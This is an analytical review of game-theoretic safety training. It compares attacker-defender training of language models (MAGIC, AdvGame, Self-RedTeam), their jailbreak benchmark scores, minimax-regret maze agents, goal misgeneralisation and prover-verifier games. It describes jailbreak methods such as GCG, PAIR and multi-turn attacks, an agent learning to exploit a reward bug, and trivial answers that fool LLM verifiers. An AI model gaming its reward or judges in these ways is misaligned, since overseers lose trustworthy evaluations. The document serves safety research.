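In the game that MAGIC actually trains, the stronger concept turns out to add nothing. The rewards follow Self-RedTeam's scheme, with $r_{\text{harm}}=1$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}=0.5$, except that the seed decides whether the defender should refuse. Since half of the seeds are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, so the defender earns at least 1 in any Nash equilibrium. Now take any prompt to which the equilibrium defender responds harmfully with probability $h$. An attacker who ignored its seed and always sent this prompt would hold the defender to an average of $1-2h$, because the gains and losses of 0.5 cancel out. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so

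$$1 \le V \le 1-2h,$$

where $V$ is the defender's equilibrium payoff. This is possible only if $h=0$. (The attacker's one other reward is for its output format, which it can earn with any prompt.) A plain Nash equilibrium of this game therefore already rules out harmful responses to every prompt. The two-prompt example behaves differently because a best response is worth more on one prompt than on the other.

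So the choice between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium matters much less here than whether training gets near either. MAGIC tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and took the levelling-off of the results as a sign of equilibrium. But PAIR, an outside attacker, succeeded against the trained 7B defender on 25.3% of harmful requests. No attacker would succeed at the theorem's equilibrium if the judge made no mistakes.

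### Is the attacker's gain the defender's loss?

AdvGame's defender has a more demanding goal than refusal. It should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe information on a related topic. The attacker rewrites both kinds of request, and a separate check rejects rewrites that change the original meaning.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a zero-sum version would make the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker earned the negative of the defender's reward, it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. AdvGame therefore swaps the two goals. On a harmful request the attacker earns a reward for compliance, and on a benign one for deflection, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. For a harmful request,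 the payoffs look roughly like this:

| Response | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Harmful compliance | Low | High | High |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

The argument is more about training than equilibrium. A defender that produced gibberish could earn more by stopping, so a zero-sum equilibrium wouldn't include gibberish either. The worry is that an attacker with an easy way to win won't learn to write convincing disguises. This is plausible, but the paper reports no run in which only the attacker's rewards differ. The argument is also weaker against Self-RedTeam, whose classifier would probably count gibberish as harmless, so its defender would earn the full reward for gibberish on a benign prompt.

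Swapping the rewards also has a drawback. Suppose the attacker can rewrite a harmful request as prompt A or prompt B. The defender deflects prompt A, which gives the defender 1 and the attacker 0. It would respond to prompt B with abuse, which would give the defender −1 and the attacker still 0, because abuse doesn't help with the request. If the attacker always sends prompt A, it has no reason to switch, and the defender has no reason to change its response to prompt B, because prompt B is never sent. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender's response to prompt B is terrible.

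A zero-sum attacker would switch to prompt B and force the defender to improve. AdvGame rewards the attacker for only some failures, so it looks only for those, and other users may come across the rest by accident.

### An equilibrium that never quite reaches zero

AdvGame closes this gap with a penalty that keeps each model close to a reference model, its starting point. For each prompt $x$, the defender maximises

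$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has exactly one solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

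with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The attacker has a similar formula, so the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The penalty also stops the attacker from dropping prompt B altogether. It keeps sending every prompt that its reference model could write, however rarely, and the defender therefore has something to lose on each of them.

But the same formula gives some probability to every response that the reference model could give, including the harmful ones. If the reference model is equally likely to give a safe response and a harmful one, and these are the only two, the harmful one keeps probability

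$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in reward. AdvGame uses $\beta=0.1$. With a gap of 1, the probability is about 0.0045% per draw, which sounds negligible, but over 10,000 draws the chance of at least one harmful response is about 36%. A popular chatbot may well receive variants of the same attack that often.

The size of the gap depends on the judge. AdvGame's judge compares two responses, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts its choices into rewards. A gap of 1 means that the judge picks the safe response 73% of the time. If it did so 99% of the time, the probability of drawing the harmful response would be about one in $10^{20}$. At 60%, it would be 1.7%. The penalty is therefore a problem mainly for borderline responses, on which the judge's choices are inconsistent.

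Another difficulty is that this equilibrium is unattainable wherever a harmful and a benign request can lead to the same prompt. The reward depends on the original request as well as the rewritten prompt, and an appendix to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* acknowledges that the optimal defender has to know that request. A released model receives only the prompt. If a burglar and a locked-out tenant type the same question about a lock, the equilibrium defender would deflect the burglar and help the tenant, but a real model has to treat them alike.

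MAGIC sets the penalty to zero, so its theoretical defender can drop harmful responses completely. An ordinary language model can't quite do this, because its output layer gives every token some probability. Rare harmful responses are what separate MAGIC's theorem from Self-RedTeam's, but MAGIC's tests wouldn't reveal them, since most of the tests make the model pick its most likely next token every time.

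### Comparing the scores

Both papers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Self-RedTeam's released version of it. Each cell below gives results for the original model, Self-RedTeam and the new method, in that order. All rows except the last show attack success rates. DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. TAP is an attacker model that explores a tree of prompts. GCG uses the defender's gradients to build an often unreadable string of tokens, which it adds to the request.

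| Test | MAGIC's measurements | AdvGame's measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 70.1% / 44.2% / 19.8% | 69.6% / 41.1% / 8.5% |
| HarmBench ready-made attacks | 36.3% / 23.7% / 5.5% | 31.6% / 16.8% / 4.7% |
| DAN | 32.7% / 32.3% / 4.3% | 36.3% / 36.3% / 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% / 31.9% / 25.3% | 45.0% / 37.2% / 7.2% |
| TAP | 63.8% / 40.0% / 35.6% | 48.8% / 40.3% / 10.0% |
| GCG | 43.9% / 22.5% / 11.3% | 61.6% / 23.4% / 25.3% |
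| X-Teaming, several turns | 94.9% / 89.9% / 85.4% | – |
| Benign prompts phrased to look harmful, answered | 99.2% / 98.0% / 96.8% | 100% / 98.4% / 94.4% |

Both methods beat Self-RedTeam on nearly everything, though the models they train answer slightly fewer benign prompts. They are harder to rank against each other, because MAGIC ran GCG for only 50 steps and PAIR for three rounds, while AdvGame used HarmBench's default settings. AdvGame does look stronger against PAIR, since both papers report similar figures for the original model and AdvGame's result is much lower than MAGIC's.

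AdvGame is weak against GCG on Qwen. Its 25.3% is slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%, though both are much better than the original model's 61.6%. AdvGame trains only against readable attacks, so GCG's strings are outside its threat set, to use the term from image classifiers. AdvGame's designers argue that a filter for improbable text can catch unreadable attacks. A developer who relies on AdvGame therefore needs that filter and has to test the two together.

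MAGIC is weak in longer conversations. X-Teaming tried ten strategies, each of up to three turns, on 158 harmful behaviours, and at least one strategy worked on 85.4% of them. Individual strategies succeeded 43.0% of the time, down from 50.7% for the original model, but most of this modest gain disappears when the attacker can retry. The theorem covers one prompt and one response. In a conversation, every possible history needs its own best response, so training has to cover far more situations.

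On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame's defender answered only 69.9% of the benign prompts phrased to look harmful, down from 98.8%. AdvGame's designers attribute this to a weaker attacker, which wrote too few convincing prompts of this kind for the defender to learn from. DAN attacks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 49.3% before training. The designers also tested a closely related Llama model that had been through latent adversarial training, in which the attacker perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. No DAN attack succeeded against that model, and it answered 68.0% of the same benign prompts. But it was much less useful in general, scoring 20.7 on the Arena-Hard benchmark against AdvGame's 41.0.

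Even an existing model's score depends on who measures it. Self-RedTeam's 7B model fails on 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks according to Liu and colleagues, on 44.2% in MAGIC's tests and on 41.1% in AdvGame's. For Llama, AdvGame's designers had to train their own copy of Self-RedTeam from the public code. That copy answered 72.8% of the disguised benign prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6%.

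The choice of judge matters even more on HarmBench's undisguised requests. MAGIC's designers scored these with Qwen3Guard, the classifier that had supplied MAGIC's training rewards, and also with GPT-4o:

| Model | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges agree about the original model but disagree about both trained ones. MAGIC removed more than 90% of the failures according to Qwen3Guard, but only about half according to GPT-4o. *MAGIC* attributes this to GPT-4o's finer scale, on which only the top score counts as a successful attack. A less flattering explanation is that training against a classifier mostly removes the failures that classifiers detect. The test procedures also differed, so the table can't show which explanation is right. GPT-4o isn't a fixed standard either. *AdvGame*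 also used it, but with different instructions, and found that Self-RedTeam failed on only 3.8% of HarmBench's undisguised requests.

### How much did the game contribute?

AdvGame retrains Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed one at a time. The results don't show that the attacker caused most of the improvement.

| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
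| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Different learning algorithm (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

In the full method, a moving average of each model's recent weights generates the training text and also becomes the final released model. This smoothing made the biggest difference on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Without it, AdvGame did worse on both than Self-RedTeam, despite the swapped rewards and separate models. Having the judge compare responses in pairs also made a large difference. Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but barely changed it on HarmBench.

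The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It uses numerical scores but keeps AdvGame's swapped rewards and separate models. It was much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and slightly better on the other two tests. Some of the improvement may come from changing the payoffs, but the judge and other details changed too. Overall, the evidence that safety training should be non-zero-sum is weak, although AdvGame as a whole works well.

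MAGIC's experiments give a different picture of what a moving attacker contributes. With the attacker frozen after its initial fine-tuning, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time, which is better than the full method's 19.8%. The defender trained against the moving attacker was more useful, however. It answered 94.5% of ordinary safe questions that contain alarming words, compared with 81.2% for the other defender, and it followed instructions better. With no attacker at all, the defender learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak and answered only 49.6% of the disguised benign prompts. (The paper gives its attack success rate on WildJailbreak as 2.4% in one place and 12.7% in another.)

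These results may differ because MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned 20 rewriting strategies, whereas AdvGame's had learned only a format. A strong fixed attacker may provide most of the safety gain, while further attacker training may help the defender tell disguised harmful requests from odd but innocent ones. If so, one reason to keep training the attacker is to avoid needless refusals, a benefit that neither paper's theory emphasises.

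### Searching for the judge's mistakes

All of these guarantees take the judge's verdicts as given. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) make the judge the target, looking for cases where a preference model (a judge that predicts which of two responses people would prefer) picks the wrong one.

Human verdicts aren't available during the search, so disagreement among five preference models serves as a sign of error. A leader model writes a response meant to keep disagreement low. A follower model sees it and writes an alternative meant to maximize disagreement. The game is zero-sum, and with penalties like AdvGame's it has a unique Stackelberg equilibrium.

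Formenti and colleagues checked the results with another language model instead of human annotators. They flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to rank in the top tenth of comparisons from the untrained pair of models. Of all the comparisons the trained pair generated, 9.6% were both flagged and found to be errors, up from 4.4% for the untrained pair.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the trained pair also produced many more flagged comparisons. About 30% of its flagged comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained pair, so a developer who pays people to label flagged comparisons would find more errors per label with the untrained models. The trained pair also produced fewer errors overall (19.4% of comparisons against 34.3%). Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all five models share. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested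 whether correcting the errors they found makes a judge harder to fool.

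## Maze-solving agents trained for minimax regret

If only harm counts, a language model that refuses every request has the smallest possible worst-case loss. Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame avoid this outcome by also rewarding the defender for answering benign prompts. But rewarding usefulness doesn't fix a pure worst-case objective. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. The entries are the agent's payoffs.

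| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 |

Policy A has the better worst case (0 against −1), so a worst-case objective selects it, even though it falls 100 short of the best achievable payoff in situation 1. Minimax regret selects policy B, which never falls more than 1 short.

Training makes the problem worse, because an adversary that only lowers the agent's reward can make the task impossible. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against such an adversary, which pushed on the robot's joints. They capped the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. Once the cap came off, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. For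 most training mixes, about 80% of the adversary's stored mazes had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents failed even in ordinary mazes.

### An adversary that gains nothing from impossible mazes

Dennis and colleagues call their alternative unsupervised environment design. The developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an adversary chooses the settings. Each complete setting is a level. The objective is minimax expected regret, which is minimax regret stated in returns instead of losses. With $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, it is

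$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\right],$$

where $\Lambda$ is the adversary's distribution over levels. A walled-off maze has zero regret because nobody can solve it, and a maze that the agent already solves perfectly has zero regret too. The adversary gains only from mazes that are solvable but defeat the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends this to games with other players, where the adversary chooses a co-player along with the level.

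Since the best achievable return is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, and use its return minus the main agent's as the regret. The adversary and the antagonist both try to increase this difference. If the three agents reach a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist also play a joint best response, the main agent's policy minimises worst-case regret. The best response must be joint because, if the main agent and the antagonist both fail in a solvable maze, the difference there is zero, and the adversary and antagonist may each be unable to increase it by changing their behaviour alone.

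Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the rewards for success are clearly separate from those for failure. Suppose success gives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and failure gives one between 0 and 0.1. An agent that succeeds in every solvable level has a maximum regret of at most 0.2, while an agent that fails in a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.7 there.

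The method worked better than the alternatives in hand-designed mazes that the agents had not seen, though they still failed most of the time. In one difficult maze they reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-case training and 0% for training on random levels. In another, they reached it in 18% of trials, while agents trained with the other two methods never did.

### When going to the corner earns full marks

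Regret can also help an agent learn the right goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for much the same behaviour in training. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after release, a mouse that learned the proxy goal will still navigate well, but to the corner instead of the cheese. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

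In the formal set-up, a level is revealing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true-goal return more than $C$ below the best possible. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Revealing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose objective value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

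By Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that maximises average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after release and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return. The proof is that such a policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in revealing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose training gets within $\varepsilon=0.02$ of the optimum, 1% of training levels are revealing, and the corner-seeking mouse earns 0 in those levels, where 1 is possible. Its average loss in training is 0.01, which is within the 0.02 tolerance. If every level after release is revealing, its average loss rises to 1.

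Raising $\alpha$ to 10% rules this mouse out, since its loss would be 0.1. But a mouse that ignores the cheese in a fifth of revealing levels loses only $0.1\times0.2=0.02$, so training may still produce it. In general, an agent can fail in a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of revealing levels and stay within the tolerance.

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value has an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under every distribution of levels, so $\alpha$ no longer matters. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy always takes the shortest path to the cheese and has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in a revealing level, and the adversary can choose to show it only revealing levels.

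The comparison overstates the advantage of regret, because a small $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve in Theorem 2. The corner-seeking mouse is 0.01 from optimal on average and 1 from optimal in worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of Theorem 2: a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret. Theorem 2 therefore identifies the right target but doesn't show that training gets close to it. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee further. If the regret it finds can be 0.1 below the worst case, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

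### How rare can revealing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, with revealing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the generated levels. The last column gives the approximate share of revealing levels that agents trained on random levels needed to generalise correctly.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy | Share needed with random levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
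| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in revealing ones, so they had kept their skills and were using them to pursue the proxy.

They then tried two regret-based methods. Robust prioritised level replay generates random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on the stored ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues had shown in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that this produces a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium. Also training on the random levels weakens the guarantee. With returns between 0 and 1, if random levels make up a share $q$ of training, worst-case regret may be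 up to $2q$ above the minimum, so the bound is useless once $q$ reaches one half. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments these edits moved walls but never moved the cheese out of the corner, so they could only produce revealing levels from levels that were already revealing.

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did so at lower percentages. ACCEL with exact regret performed best, and it did well in all three environments even when only 0.001% of levels were revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed exact regret by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. The regret-based methods worked because the adversary found the rare revealing levels and showed them to the agent far more often than they would have appeared by chance.

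Longer training on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish maze, it eventually fixed the problem at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares, 1.5 billion steps still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Regret-based training failed in some cases. Every method except ACCEL with exact regret produced proxy-seeking agents when the share of revealing levels was too low. Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The worst result was in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than training on random levels when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own results. Ordinary levels there have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible, while revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

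The exact thresholds shouldn't be carried over to other systems. The agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. With one channel each, even training on random levels was fairly robust at low shares of revealing levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that conspicuous features shape what an agent pursues. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. This suggests that adding revealing levels late in training may not fully remove a proxy learned early.

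### What the adversary has to know

Theorem 2 assumes that the adversary can choose any level that might occur after release. If no revealing level is available, regret can't help, because the corner-seeking mouse has zero regret in every level that training includes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training setting but diverge elsewhere, training may return a capable agent with the wrong goal. In the cheese mazes, the remedy was to let ACCEL's edits move the cheese, which filled its store with revealing levels even when the generator produced none. A developer who knows that the cheese's position matters can easily allow this, but one who hasn't thought of the proxy may not include the relevant edit.

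The reward must also be correct in revealing levels. Suppose a bug gives a large reward for standing beside a certain wall in a few rare mazes. Training on random levels would mostly miss the bug, but a regret-maximising adversary would look for those mazes, because an agent that ignores the wall falls far short of the highest available reward. The agent would then learn to exploit the bug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a step in this direction by training against a set of plausible rewards instead of one.

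Finally, calculating regret requires the best return an agent could have achieved in a level. In the cheese experiments, regret was estimated as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average there. In a maze that the agent has never solved, both numbers are zero, so the estimated regret is zero even if the true regret is 1. This explains the failure in keys and chests, where an agent seldom does well in a revealing level by luck.

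Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that the usual regret estimates also miss mazes where the agent must fetch a key to get past a locked door. They propose an estimate based on how far the agent falls short of its own predictions, which finds harder levels and improves results. But this estimate can mistake impossible levels for hard ones, so they score any level the agent has never solved as zero, which means the method again misses some solvable levels.

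Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, a score that favours levels the agent solves only some of the time. A common formula is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so the score is highest at 50% and zero for a level that the agent always fails. Learnability may be a good guide to what an agent can learn next, but it lacks the minimax-regret guarantee.

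### Scoring refusals by regret: an illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payoff is 1 for a helpful answer to a benign request, 0 for a refusal, and −5 for helping with a harmful request. The best achievable payoff is then 1 on a benign request and 0 on a harmful one.

| Model | Benign request | Harmful request | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
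| Answers 95% of benign and 2% of harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answers everything | 1 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Harmful requests are like the walled-off mazes because no model can score above 0 on them. Refusing everything is therefore optimal under a pure worst-case objective, even though the payoffs reward helpful answers. Minimax regret favours the second model when the penalty for helping with a harmful request is 5, but with a penalty of 50, that model's worst regret would be 1, the same as that of the model that refuses everything.

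Regret also treats a missed benefit and a harm as interchangeable. If helping with a harmful request does 5 units of harm and helping with a harmless one does 1 unit of good, a model that helps with a fifth of harmful requests has the same worst-case regret, 1, as a model that refuses everything. Only the first model leaves people worse off than if the developer had released nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this objection to measuring performance against the optimum in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose comparing performance with a baseline in which nobody deploys the agent, and calling it catastrophic only if it falls far enough below that baseline.

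Another difficulty is that the model sometimes can't tell which situation it is in, as when the burglar and the locked-out tenant type the same question about a lock. If the model answers with probability $a$, its regret is $1-a$ for the tenant and $5a$ for the burglar. Its worst-case regret is lowest at $a=1/6$, where both regrets are about 0.83.

Every model's worst-case regret is at least 0.83, so the objective doesn't penalize smaller regrets on other requests. A model could refuse 83% of plainly benign requests, or help with one in six plainly harmful ones, and still be optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for agents that can't see the whole level is weaker by this kind of gap.

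Training can get stuck for the same reason. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, once the agent reaches the unavoidable regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no further improvement is possible. The paper proposes a refinement of minimax regret to deal with this. In the example, a rule that also reduced regret on the remaining prompts would correct the model's behaviour on plainly benign and plainly harmful requests. But the model would still answer the question about the lock one time in six, so a burglar could get an answer by asking repeatedly.

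## Prover-verifier games: who should commit first

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame train a model against a judge whose verdicts they take as given, whereas prover-verifier games train the judge itself. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games for yes-or-no questions. The judge, called the verifier, is a weak but trusted network that has to answer correctly. A stronger, untrusted network, the prover, sends it one message about each question and always argues for "yes". The prover is therefore helping when the true answer is yes, but when the answer is no, it is an attacker and the verifier is the defender.

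With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), $z$ for the message and $p_v$ for the probability that the verifier puts on an answer, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\right].$$

Anil and colleagues want the verifier to end up complete and sound, in the sense used in the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. The verifier needs both properties, because one that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

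### Eight orders of play

Each player chooses a strategy, meaning the weights of its network. At some point the players learn the instance, a particular question with its correct answer. Anil and colleagues worked through all eight possible orders. In the table, braces mark simultaneous moves. "Necessary" means that every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" means that every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol.

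| Order | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| {Prover, verifier}, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, {prover, verifier} | No | No | Trivial verifier |
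| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Half of the possible orders of commitment fail because the verifier chooses its weights after the instance is known. It can then ignore the prover and always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is correct for that instance. This achieves zero loss without giving the verifier a method for answering other instances.

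If the prover commits first and the verifier responds before the instance arrives, the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this strategy flood-the-zone, after the propaganda technique of putting out so much noise that nobody can tell what is true. If both commit at once, they face a coordination problem. A verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends useless ones form a Nash equilibrium, because neither can start a working protocol alone.

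### A certificate and a blank

A two-message game, adapted from one in the paper, shows all of this except the trivial verifier. The correct answer is yes for half of the instances. On those, the prover can send either a certificate or a blank, and on the rest it can send only the blank. The verifier sees only the message, and losses are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

Let the verifier lead, and suppose it commits to answering yes with probability 0.99 after a certificate and 0.01 after a blank. On a yes instance, a certificate costs the prover about 0.01 bits and a blank costs 6.6, so it sends the certificate. The verifier is then right 99% of the time, and it can get as close to 100% as it likes. (It should stop just short. If a blank had no chance at all of a yes, the no instances would make the prover's average loss infinite whatever it did elsewhere, and a prover that cares only about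 the average would have no reason to send certificates.)

Now let the prover lead. The verifier's best response is to answer yes with the true probability of yes given the message.

| Certificates sent on yes instances | Verifier's chance of yes after a certificate | After a blank | Prover's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1/3 | 1.19 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

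Whatever the prover does, the verifier's chance of answering yes averages one half over all instances. The prover's logarithmic reward is lower on average when that chance varies between instances, so the prover prefers to send only blanks. If the reward simply counted yes answers, the prover would be indifferent, so it would still have no incentive to send informative messages.

If the prover and verifier move simultaneously, the useful protocol is one equilibrium. In another, the prover sends only blanks and the verifier answers yes half the time, whether it receives a blank or a certificate. As in MAGIC's two-prompt example, the verifier's poor response to certificates doesn't lower its payoff, because the prover never sends any.

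Which player should commit first depends on the purpose of the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the prover commit first, because its method of constructing an efficient opponent works only once the prover is fixed. A verifier that will face unseen provers should commit first instead, because it has to be fixed before those provers are known.

### Why the verifier's commitment is enough

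The proof for the two successful orders assumes that some complete and sound verifier exists among those the developer could train. Suppose the players use a complete and sound protocol. The verifier's loss is zero, so the verifier can't improve. The prover already convinces the verifier whenever the correct answer is yes and can't convince it when the answer is no, so the prover can't improve either. Every complete and sound protocol is therefore an equilibrium, and the same argument works for Nash equilibria.

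Conversely, suppose a verifier is not both complete and sound. Then either some yes instance has no message that fully convinces it, or some no instance has a message that can fool it, which an optimal prover will find. In both cases the verifier's loss is above zero. It could have had zero loss by committing to the complete and sound strategy, because the prover would have responded with correct proofs, so the defective verifier can't be an equilibrium leader. This half of the argument fails for Nash equilibrium because it relies on the prover changing its messages when the verifier changes its strategy, and Nash equilibrium holds those messages fixed.

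As in the repaired theorem for Self-RedTeam, the result depends heavily on the assumption, and a small network may be unable to represent any complete and sound verifier for a hard problem.

### Freezing the verifier

Leader's equilibria are hard to compute, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks with ordinary alternating updates, which are meant to find a Nash equilibrium, and then checked whether the result was also a leader's equilibrium. High accuracy during training would not have shown this, because the verifier might have been relying on a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer and that a different prover might not have.

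They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. In one test, they kept training the prover. In the other, they replaced the prover with a numerical optimiser that searched for the message most likely to make the verifier accept each instance. These attacks match the two successful rows of the table, in which the prover chooses before or after it knows the instance. Freezing the verifier is the right test for a leader because a leader's strategy is only as good as its result against a best response, and a verifier that keeps learning during the attack hasn't committed to a strategy. As with Go programs, the attack is a search, so it may miss convincing false proofs.

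One task was a larger version of the certificate game. In the other, the prover saw a 10-by-10 image containing a plus sign and argued that the plus was blue, while the verifier could look only at small patches. The trained prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the most convincing patch. For comparison, Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers with fully cooperative provers.

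Every frozen verifier still accepted all the true yes instances. Those trained in the game rejected all the false ones too, except that their score on the image task was 99% against directly optimised messages. Those trained cooperatively rejected none. (The paper's tables call this measure precision, but a verifier that accepts every true yes can't have zero precision. The figures seem to be specificity, the share of no instances rejected, which is the word in the captions.)

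The image result comes from the best checkpoint of the best of four training runs, and Anil and colleagues report that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. So the experiment shows that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not that a developer who stops training at an arbitrary point will have one. Choosing the checkpoint by its score under attack also inflates that score somewhat, so a fresh attack on the chosen checkpoint would be a fairer test.

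Much cruder attacks can fool judges that weren't trained this way. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in reinforcement learning, answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

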